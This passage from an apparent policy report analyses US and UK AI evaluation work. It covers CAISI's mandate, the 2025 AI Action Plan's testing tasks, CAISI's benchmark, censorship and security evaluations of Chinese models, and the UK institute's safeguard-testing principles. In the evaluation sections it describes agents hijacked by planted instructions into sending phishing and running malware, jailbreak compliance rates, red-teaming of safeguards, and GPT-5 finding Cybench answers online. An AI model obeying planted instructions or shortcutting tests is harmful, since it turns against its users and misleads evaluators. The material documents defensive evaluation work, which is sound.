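The first of the institute's six tasks is to produce guidance on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to work with other parts of NIST to help industry write voluntary standards. Evaluation guidance was therefore still part of its job, but with a narrower aim. The institute had written AI 800-1 to improve the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of models, while the new task covers only security.

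CAISI's second task is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. The department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These three had been central to AI 800-1, so the topics of testing hardly changed. The word "demonstrable", which the department did not define, could matter more. Read strictly, it would exclude dangers that no one has yet shown in practice, most obviously a loss of human control over AI systems. Kyle had explicitly kept that risk within the UK institute's remit. Lutnick neither named it nor ruled it out, and the words "such as" leave CAISI some freedom to include it.

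The third and fourth tasks concern foreign AI. CAISI is to compare the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, and to study the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It is also to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways for someone to control or enter a system. These tasks were the largest addition to the evaluation work. Some of this work is ordinary security testing, and a backdoor would be a problem whoever put it there. But measuring how widely people use Chinese models is useful for understanding trade and influence, not for judging whether a model is safe to use.

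The fifth task is to work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods and evaluations. This largely continued existing practice, since the institute had set up a taskforce in November 2024 to test models for national security risks with other agencies.

The sixth task, which has little to do with evaluation, is to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. A testing body wants other countries to trust its measurements, but they may trust CAISI's less when it is also lobbying against their laws and publishing assessments of their companies' products.

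The department did not mention AI 800-1, bias or effects on society. It also did not list any work for CAISI to stop, so most conclusions about the end of earlier work rest on what the department left out.

### Continuity or a change of priorities

One reading of the renaming is that the same organisation continued its testing under a name that suited the new administration. In slides for its advisory committee a week after the announcement, NIST (2025) left out Lutnick's remarks on censorship and stressed that CAISI would stay within NIST and work with its other AI programmes. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that Lutnick had indicated the change would not abandon safety concerns. MeriTalk's interpretation is generous, because Lutnick's announcement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name and promises instead that systems will remain secure.

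The other reading is that the priorities changed. Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School a month after the announcement, argued this. He called the renaming a pivot from a vision of AI governance that emphasised long-term risk and public accountability to a competing one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all".

The evidence for continuity is good for testing, since CAISI stayed in NIST and kept its voluntary agreements and main test subjects. It is weaker for staff, since the director had left and layoffs had threatened others. Testing could also have continued with a different purpose. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported NIST's explanation that its new agreements built on earlier partnerships, renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan.

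For evaluation guidance, Carvao's reading fits the record better, although "above all" is too strong, since the institute still had to test whether models could help with chemical weapons. Its most developed guidance, AI 800-1, stopped at a second draft. The new task list did not mention that draft. It called for security guidelines and added work on foreign competitors, which AI 800-1 had not covered.

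## July 2025: the evaluation tasks in the US AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick set out CAISI's tasks, the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*. Trump had ordered the plan in January, in the same executive order that put Biden's AI work under review. The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and all three contain recommendations about testing AI.

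The White House asked NIST for new evaluation guidance, mainly for federal agencies that use AI. It did not ask for advice to developers on managing misuse, which was the purpose of NIST's draft AI 800-1, and it did not mention the draft.

### The tasks

The table lists the plan's recommendations on evaluation in the order they appear in AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). None has a deadline. The only frequency specified is for CAISI's meetings, which are to take place at least twice a year.

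| Agency named | Verb | Task |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | revise | The AI Risk Management Framework, to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change |
| None | update | Federal purchasing guidelines, so that agencies contract only with developers whose large language models are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias" |
| CAISI | conduct research and, "as appropriate", publish | Evaluations of Chinese frontier models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points |
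| Regulators, with support from NIST's evaluation work | establish | Sandboxes or centres of excellence where companies can test AI tools if they share the results |
| NIST | launch | Efforts in fields such as healthcare and energy to develop standards and measure AI's effect on productivity |
| Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, CAISI, National Science Foundation (NSF), academics | coordinate | A hackathon to test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws |
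| NIST, including CAISI | publish | Guidelines and resources for agencies to run their own evaluations |
| NIST, Energy, NSF, other science agencies | support | The science of measuring and evaluating AI models |
| CAISI | convene | Meetings of agencies and researchers on how to build evaluations |
| Energy, NSF | invest in | Testbeds for trying out AI systems in secure, real-world settings |
| Commerce | convene | The NIST AI Consortium, to develop new measurement science |
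| Defense | establish | A virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems |
| NIST | consider developing | A guideline and voluntary benchmark for detecting deepfakes in evidence |
| Director of National Intelligence, consulting Defense and CAISI | publish | A standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies |
| NIST, including CAISI | partner with industry | To include AI in the standards and practices of incident response teams |
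| None | modify | The government's cybersecurity incident playbooks, to cover AI |
| CAISI, with other agencies | evaluate | Frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers |
| CAISI, with national security agencies | evaluate and assess | Security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems |
| NIST, CAISI, Energy, Defense, intelligence agencies | prioritise | Recruiting leading AI researchers |
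| CAISI, national security agencies, research institutions | build, maintain and update | National security evaluations (this recommendation appears again under biosecurity) |

### The evaluations ecosystem

Five of these recommendations come from the section "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem". The White House described evaluations there as how the AI industry assesses performance and reliability, and said regulators should eventually explore using them to apply existing law to AI. The section does not mention misuse. It seems to be written for a department or regulator that needs to know whether a system works well enough to use.

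The guidelines for agencies are the clearest case of newly assigned evaluation guidance. They are meant to help each agency test AI for its "distinct missions and operations" and for compliance with existing law, which call for different tests. An office that wants to use a model to answer letters about benefits needs to know how often the model makes mistakes on the kinds of cases the office handles, which a public benchmark is unlikely to measure. To check compliance, the office would have to test for whatever the law forbids, which could include discrimination, even though the White House wanted to remove diversity and equity from NIST's main framework. Later NIST documents relevant to this task include its January 2026 draft on benchmarks, its February 2026 statistical guidance and *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft dated 7 August.

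The task of supporting measurement science is much less specific, but it was needed, since the institute had admitted in AI 800-1 that it was unclear how a measured capability relates to actual harm. The recommendation on the NIST consortium is nearly the same, as its members are to identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics". The White House already left the word "safety" out of the consortium's name.

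A testbed is a controlled setting that resembles the place where people will use a system, such as a farm or a clinic. The White House wanted researchers to use testbeds to develop new products and bring them to market, so evaluation is only part of their purpose. NSF has since funded testbeds in agriculture, transport, disaster response and wireless systems, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). In July 2026 NIST started a testbed programme that evaluates models on data it keeps private, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports. This matters because a model that has seen the questions in training can score well without having the skill being tested.

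The White House also wanted NIST to measure how much AI increases productivity on realistic tasks. This resembles an uplift study, except that the tester would hope for a large effect.

The emphasis on adoption lasted. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI:

- spreading AI through the US economy;
- shaping international conditions in favour of American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
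- supporting secure deployment;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

Testing whether American models could help someone make a weapon is not on the list by name, although it could come under secure deployment.

### Testing frontier models for national security

In the plan's security section, the White House gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks, security vulnerabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Lutnick had listed fewer types of weapons and told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. The White House wrote of "novel" risks that models "may pose" in the near future, which allows CAISI to test for dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated.

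The White House reasoned that the United States was ahead in AI, so the risks found in American models probably showed what adversaries would soon have. On this argument, testing an American model is useful even if its developer keeps attackers from using it. But CAISI was to do the testing "in partnership with" developers, and the White House did not propose to replace the reporting duty that Trump had revoked in January, so a company could still refuse.

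The risks that CAISI was to test for did not include loss of human control. The closest item was a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to lead with CAISI and NSF. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that January, explains "AI control" as keeping AI systems under human control. The White House therefore treated control as a research problem and set no evaluation task for it, apart from the unexplained "use control" in the hackathon. The UK institute, in contrast, was still evaluating models for loss of control.

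Much of the recommendation on adversaries' systems repeats Lutnick's statement, but the White House added a particular concern about foreign AI in critical infrastructure.

The biosecurity recommendation is weaker than it looks, because it repeats the one on national security evaluations word for word and specifies no biological capability, type of test or agency with biological expertise. The rest of the biosecurity section is about screening people who order synthetic DNA. AI 800-1 had gone much further in its appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The institute returned to measuring uplift in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft of 24 November.

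The White House named CAISI in 17 recommendations, counting the duplicate, which was a lot to ask of a small body that had just survived layoffs. In a roundup for the Emerging Technology Observatory, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted how many of the security tasks went to CAISI or called for its involvement. The White House also recommended hiring more researchers, but the recommendation came with no funding.

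### Political tests of Chinese models

The plan lists the evaluations for Communist Party positions separately from the security tests, under a heading about free speech and American values. They measure what a model tells its users, while a test for backdoors measures whether someone else can control the model.

Censorship and talking points also need different tests. To detect censorship, a tester can ask about subjects that the Chinese government restricts, ask comparable questions about other countries, and count how often the model refuses or leaves out well-known facts. Talking points are harder to test for because the tester has to decide which statements count as the party's line, and some of those statements may be true or widely held elsewhere. The White House gave no method for this. It asked CAISI to publish results only "as appropriate", which left CAISI free to keep them private.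 CAISI published its first evaluation of this kind, of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025.

This task did not cover American models. For them, the White House recommended purchasing rules against ideological bias, which would apply only to models the government buys. Kyle had kept the UK institute out of questions about political bias, whereas the plan explicitly recommended that CAISI study it, though only in one country's models.

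### Deepfakes and incident response

In the most weakly worded task in the table, the White House asked NIST to "consider developing" Guardians of Forensic Evidence, its existing programme for evaluating deepfake detection, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. The reason given was that fake recordings could deny people justice in court. A shared benchmark would help a judge decide how far to trust a detection tool, provided the test material is as good as the fakes that people submit.

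Four months earlier, NIST had removed work on authenticating content and labelling synthetic media from its consortium agreement. The White House was also telling NIST to take misinformation out of its risk framework. It seems to have seen fake evidence as a problem for courts and misinformation as a matter of free speech. The technical work still overlaps, because a tool that detects forged recordings in a trial can also detect them on social media.

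Incident response mostly concerns what to do after a system fails or someone attacks it, but incidents can also happen during a test. NIST held a workshop on incident response in May 2026 and announced the workshop report on 2 November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The agency plans to update its main guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. In October 2026, CAISSI and two security agencies issued practices for incidents in training and evaluation, which NIST described as progress on the plan's recommendation.

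### Revising the Risk Management Framework

The White House told NIST to remove all references to three subjects from the AI Risk Management Framework but did not identify the passages it objected to. It named only the framework, not the Generative AI Profile that accompanies it.

The effect of this recommendation depends on how literally NIST reads it. *AI RMF 1.0* doesn't use any of the three terms in its executive summary, but it does warn there that AI can worsen inequitable outcomes and harm the planet, and it calls sustainability a core concept of responsible AI. It also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems, including "fair with their harmful biases managed". The summary could stay as it is if NIST deletes only the named terms. But if NIST also deletes the ideas behind them, fairness might disappear from the list, and organisations that follow the framework would have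 less reason to test for it.

NIST accepted the task. In June 2026 it stated on the main page for its *AI Risk Management Framework* that it was revising version 1.0. By August it had added a notice above the executive summary that cites the White House's instruction and describes a revised version as "in progress". No revised version seems to have appeared by the end of November 2026, sixteen months after the plan, but there is no reason to call the revision paused. The 2023 text, including its material on fairness, therefore remains current. NIST has also continued to build on the framework, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a new profile for operators of critical infrastructure.

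### What force the plan has

The plan makes recommendations and is not law. Its introduction, reproduced on Ernest Chiang's website, states its objective as "to articulate policy recommendations", and each list of tasks has the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". The House Science Committee used the same language in its briefing, writing that the White House "encourages" NIST to revise the framework and "recommends" that agencies build an evaluations ecosystem. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy oversees the work, but the plan sets no penalty for an agency that does nothing.

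NIST treated the recommendations as more than advice. It wrote in its notice on the framework that the plan "tasked" it with several actions, and in its bulletin on the incident workshop it called the plan a "federal directive". This is understandable, since NIST is part of the executive branch and its leaders answer to the President. A White House recommendation can work much like an order for an agency that wants to comply, but outsiders can't use it to force the agency to act.

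One task in the table clearly became binding. Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on the day he released the plan. According to the House Science Committee, the order directs agency heads to buy only large language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing information about a model, such as its evaluations. The order therefore gave companies that sell to the government a reason to run and document tests, but it did not oblige anyone else to do so.

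The other evaluation tasks seem to have remained recommendations. Two later presidential memoranda on national security, NSPM-11 and NSPM-12, are binding, but the Wilson Center does not describe either as requiring evaluations or evaluation guidance. By its account, NSPM-11 directed agencies to speed up access to advanced models, plan high-security computing and form security partnerships with companies, and NSPM-12 dealt with cloud security and cyber governance.

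The National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, required NIST to create the Risk Management Framework, so NIST has a statutory reason to maintain one whatever the plan recommends. CAISI's work has no such basis in law. In 2024 the House Science Committee approved a bill to authorise a similar centre, but it had not become law when the committee held its hearing in January 2026.

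### Progress after one year

The Wilson Center, a Washington research organisation, checked the public record for all of the plan's recommendations, which it counted as 103. These were its results as of 27 August 2026:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partially implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

About 59% were therefore complete or partly implemented. The total number of actions depends on how one divides the text. Justin Curl, who sorted them by agency, counted roughly 125 to 150, depending on how he treated collaborations. "Completed" is a modest standard, requiring only that the administration had produced a public administrative output, such as a document or programme. Work on actions marked "not publicly verifiable" may still have taken place, and some national security testing would be secret in any case.

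The Wilson Center gave no separate count for the evaluation tasks, but it wrote that model evaluation had "moved further" than some other parts of the plan. It pointed to CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models, including a preliminary one with the UK institute, and judged that these amounted to a working evaluation function. But it found no public evidence of how agencies used the results when buying systems or protecting infrastructure. This is a serious gap, since the White House had presented evaluations as a tool for such decisions. The Wilson Center excused the gap by pointing to confusion within the industry about what benchmarks are good for, but better guidance for agencies was supposed to reduce that confusion.

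It found less on biosecurity. Its specific findings concern DNA screening, which had no new enforcement mechanism, and it reported nothing about biological evaluations of models.

The Wilson Center's audit is sympathetic to the administration, but it found that progress was strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. Evaluation guidance is one such case, because NIST can complete the task by publishing guidelines. The audit's count would be the same even if no agency ever used the guidelines to run a test.

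### Approval and criticism

Groups concerned with AI risk mostly liked the evaluation tasks. Bullock (2025) wrote *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* for the Institute for Law & AI on the day of the release. He welcomed the national security testing, the evaluations ecosystem, the interpretability research and the work on incident response. He also called the science of evaluating AI "still in its infancy" and cautioned that the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) called the biosecurity and cybersecurity recommendations prudent and approved of CAISI's role.

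Nothing in the plan would let CAISI or anyone else hold back a model that did badly in a test. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, therefore went too far in its praise when it compared the evaluations ecosystem to the Food and Drug Administration's approvals. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the agency approves it.

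Bullock's ten highlights do not include the tasks on ideology, so his approval does not count in their favour. The main objection to these tasks is that bias is a scientific matter, not an ideological one. Smith had already made this objection to Trump's January order, and it applies most strongly to the Risk Management Framework. The White House told NIST to delete the framework's references to these subjects without arguing that NIST's advice on them was mistaken or that the risks were small. An organisation whose hiring software treats applicants unequally will have the same problem whether or not the framework mentions it.

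The White House argued that AI bought by the government should reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas". A buyer can fairly want that from a supplier, and may also want to know whether a Chinese model withholds facts about Chinese politics. The objection to the evaluations of Chinese models is therefore weaker, as long as CAISI publishes its questions and grading rules and does not present political slant as a security flaw.

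So far the approval has been better supported than the criticism, because CAISI has published evaluations and NIST has not yet removed anything from the framework. The revised version could change that, especially if NIST drops fairness from its characteristics of trustworthy AI.

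## From September 2025: CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, ten weeks after the Action Plan recommended such work. CAISI tested three models from DeepSeek. Its later pages on Chinese models refer readers to this report for an explanation of how the tests work.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of them on performance. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

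The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks. In December 2025 CAISI published a table that puts most of these models beside a newer Chinese one, Kimi K2 Thinking. These are some of its scores, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
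|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cyber | Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| Science and knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Science and knowledge | MMMLU | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Science and knowledge | GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
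| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

The table has no error margins. V3.1 trails GPT-5 on all eight lines but beats gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model listed, on six.

CAISI also concluded that DeepSeek's models cost more to use. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average across the 13 performance benchmarks. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), this was GPT-5-mini. The 35% figure compares the cost of completing the tasks, which depends on both the number of tokens (units of text) a model uses and the price of each.

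To test security, CAISI measured agents' vulnerability to hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. CAISI's announcement gives only this ratio, not the rate for either group. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

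The safeguard test combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request so that the model does not refuse. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests and the American reference models to 8%. Like the UK institute's test of criminal requests, the test measured compliance, not uplift. CAISI changed this part of the method in 2026.

### How CAISI scored political narratives

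To test for the Communist Party talking points mentioned in the Action Plan, CAISI wrote 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI asked the models these questions in English and Chinese and counted how many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives appeared in the answers.

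CAISI defined the resulting "CCP alignment score" in December as the average percentage of party talking points that a model aligns with when asked a question from the set. A score of 26% means that answers agreed, on average, with about a quarter of the talking points attached to their questions, not that a quarter of the answers were propaganda.

CAISI's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American ones. The absolute numbers are less dramatic. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, while the American models scored 2–3%. The American models' nonzero scores suggest that some of the listed narratives also appear in uncensored answers.

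For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI added questions and talking points and also tested in Spanish and Arabic, so it warned against comparing the new scores with September's. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, much like R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. It scored 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are more informative than the September ratio because they show that the model behaves quite differently for English-speaking and Chinese-speaking users.

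CAISI labels these results "censorship", but the score measures agreement with talking points. A model that refuses to answer agrees with none, so on CAISI's definition it should score as uncensored. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark study of Taiwan's sovereignty, instead treats refusal as "hard" censorship and evasion as "soft" censorship.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's answers deviate from those of other models, so it doesn't have to define the party line. On 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, R1 deviated more than the comparison models in all ten categories. The paper acknowledges that most of the comparison models were Western and that Asian ones might have given a different result.

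### The later evaluations

CAISI narrowed what it published over the following ten months. None of the three evaluations from 2026 includes a score for political narratives, and CAISI gave no reason for leaving it out.

| Published | Model | What CAISI measured | Stated position against US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Capability, cost, hijacking, safeguards, narratives, adoption | Behind on almost every benchmark |
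| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, narratives, adoption | Behind the leading models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | About 8 months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | Similar to a model released six months earlier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber capability and safeguards only | "Significantly below" the best in cyber |

CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. That description understates its result on CVE-Bench, where it scored almost 14 points higher than V3.1.

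With DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) began to express the gap in months. It used a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has a capability θᵢ and task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of success is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model succeeds half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and rescales them so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28 (95% confidence intervals). On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

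CAISI then identified GPT-5, which was about eight months old, as the American model with a similar score. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 level with models only two months old. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and that V4 did worse on several that DeepSeek had not reported, including some that are not public.

The single figure does not show how widely the gap varied between benchmarks. V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but scored 32% on a set of difficult hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 71%. CAISI ran only some of those challenges on V4 and estimated the rest of its score statistically.

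V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, reversing CAISI's September finding on cost. The difference ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI used the developers' listed prices and compared costs only on tasks that both models had solved. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse than V4 or cost significantly more per token.

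CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that model, from another Beijing company, level with GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. In cyber capability, GLM-5.2 matched a model only four months older. The change from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2 doesn't necessarily mean the gap shrank, because CAISI changed the test. The V4 estimate gave a fifth of the weight to abstract reasoning, where V4 did poorly, and the GLM-5.2 estimate left it out.

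GLM-5.2's security results were better than DeepSeek's. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and used the most effective one in each situation, but none succeeded. When an automated system tailored attacks to the model, they did work, though less easily than on other open-weight models. In the safeguard tests, CAISI now measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, and jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten exploit-development tasks that did not state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

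*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a joint publication by the UK institute and CAISI. It was a departure for the UK, because Kyle had said in Munich that the UK could not discuss the results of such tests publicly. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, control over what the target executes, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes noted that the network had no active defenders. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber capability was also more uncertain than those for other models because it was based on a single benchmark.

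### Whether an outsider could repeat the tests

The GLM-5.2 report has the fullest documentation of the 2026 reports. CAISI listed the model version, hardware, settings and token budgets, and gave standard errors for nearly all the capability scores. It ran the tests in Inspect, the UK institute's free software, and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's own results. A well-equipped laboratory could download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public benchmarks, such as the 489 software problems in SWE-bench Verified or the 285 hacking challenges in CTF-Archive.

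Outsiders could not repeat the American half of the comparison, because CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that had some safeguards switched off and are not available to the public. The hijacking and safeguard benchmarks are also private, as is PortBench, the software test CAISI relied on to dispute Z.ai's claims about coding. In May 2026 CAISI promised fuller accounts of PortBench and of the statistical method, but the July report describes both only briefly.

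In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objected to the private benchmarks in the September evaluation, which he called "advocacy research". He makes "uncensored" open models, so he has an interest in the argument. Private questions are more likely to stay out of training data, and CAISI's disagreement with DeepSeek over V4 shows why this matters. But only the questions need to be secret. CAISI could have published the number of biology questions, which the GLM-5.2 report omits, and the numerical results for hijacking and safeguards, which that report shows only in charts.

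Small details of this kind can change a result. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, a larger difference than most of those between the models. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the Chrome benchmark in the report on that model and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later, and CAISI did not explain the difference. CAISI also updated its published pages on DeepSeek, both Kimi models and V4 without listing the changes.

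Records of what the models did during the tests would help too. When CAISI reviewed such records, it found three cases of GPT-5 solving a Cybench task by finding the answer online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. These cannot account for GPT-5's lead of more than 33 points over V3.1 on the 40-task benchmark, but a reader who sees only the scores cannot discover them. CAISI covered reporting in its January 2026 draft on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2.

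### Disputes over fairness and purpose

Hartford complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models such as Meta's Llama, which he said would have shown that weak safeguards are common to open models. He overlooked gpt-oss, an open model that was one of the four comparators. His complaint is still partly valid for the safeguard result, because CAISI did not say in its announcement whether the 8% average includes gpt-oss. The GLM-5.2 results are evidence against both Hartford's explanation and any suggestion that Chinese models are inherently insecure, since GLM-5.2 is open and Chinese and resisted attacks fairly well.

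Hartford also accused CAISI of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, and downloaded weights, which send nothing. The tests do not blur it, because CAISI ran the weights on its own machines and its findings concern the model's behaviour, not where a user's data goes. CAISI also did not claim in its announcement to have found a backdoor or any spying, though Hartford wrote as if it had.

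A better version of this objection is that CAISI compared bare Chinese models with finished American products. In the 2026 security tests, CAISI left the American companies' additional filters on and added none to the Chinese models. It argued, correctly, that people who run the weights at home get the models without added filters, and it warned that the developers' own online services might give different results. The political scores may be just as sensitive to hosting. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found that R1 did not stand out on Chinese topics when Amazon's cloud service hosted it. But research cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* found that R1's censorship carries over to smaller models trained on its output, which suggests that much of it is in the weights.

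Hartford's most serious charge is that the evaluation was industrial policy presented as science. Lutnick's remarks in CAISI's announcement lend support to that charge. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told Axios he hoped the report would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Jack Burnham, in FDD's *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), read the same results as near parity in science and mathematics and used them to argue for tighter export controls. CAISI's scores support Burnham's reading of those subjects, but they support Lutnick's claim only on cyber tasks.

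A political motive would not make the measurements wrong, and others have found similar results. Three months earlier, China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) had used data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai to report that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled DeepSeek model to date. CAISI has also published results that do not fit Lutnick's message, such as V4's lower cost.

Hartford is right, however, that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. The Action Plan had asked only about Chinese models, which explains the omission but does not justify it. CAISI's scale measures only how often a model repeats the Chinese government's positions, so a low score does not show whether the model is neutral.

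## 2025 and 2026: what the UK institute published after the renaming

The UK institute (AISI) published more evaluation guidance in 2025 and 2026 than in its first year. Most of it concerns method, such as how to get a model to perform at its best or how to analyse the scores. This advice applies to any kind of risk, so Kyle's narrower remit affected it less than one might expect. The institute published nothing new on testing for bias, which is the clearest sign of the new remit.

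### Principles for testing safeguards

AISI's principles for evaluating safeguards came before its new remit, though they are the guidance that sounds most like a product of it. AISI's *Blog* lists them under 4 February 2025, ten days before Kyle's speech in Munich.

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, by the institute's Safeguards Team, proposed five steps for developers to test safeguards and present the results in a standard way. The team added a template of questions for developers to answer. The table is based on the summary in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*.

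| Step | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| State the requirements | What the safeguards must prevent, which attackers the developer has in mind, and any assumptions |
| Plan the safeguards | Those that stop a user from getting harmful output, those that keep attackers off the system altogether, and those that keep the others working over time |
| Gather evidence | Results from red-teaming, existing test sets and automated attacks, with outsiders either collecting the evidence or checking it |
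| Plan regular reassessment | How the developer will repeat the tests as new jailbreaks appear |
| Decide whether this is enough | A justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on doing so, for outside review and possibly for publication with redactions |

The first step turns a policy into a requirement that a tester can check. If a company forbids users to carry out cyber-attacks with its model, for example, the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. No developer could meet that requirement literally, since every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards. A usable requirement has to specify how much effort an attacker should need, and the institute left that choice to the developer. A company could therefore follow all five steps and pass by setting an easy target.

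AISI addressed part of this problem in May 2025 in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. The accompanying paper, *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, works through a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In its example, a hypothetical developer has a red team attack its safeguards and estimates the effort needed to evade them. The developer then puts that estimate into a mathematical model of uplift and uses the result to argue that the remaining risk is low. This connects a test result to a decision about release, but the argument can be no better than the uplift model, and uplift is expensive to measure.

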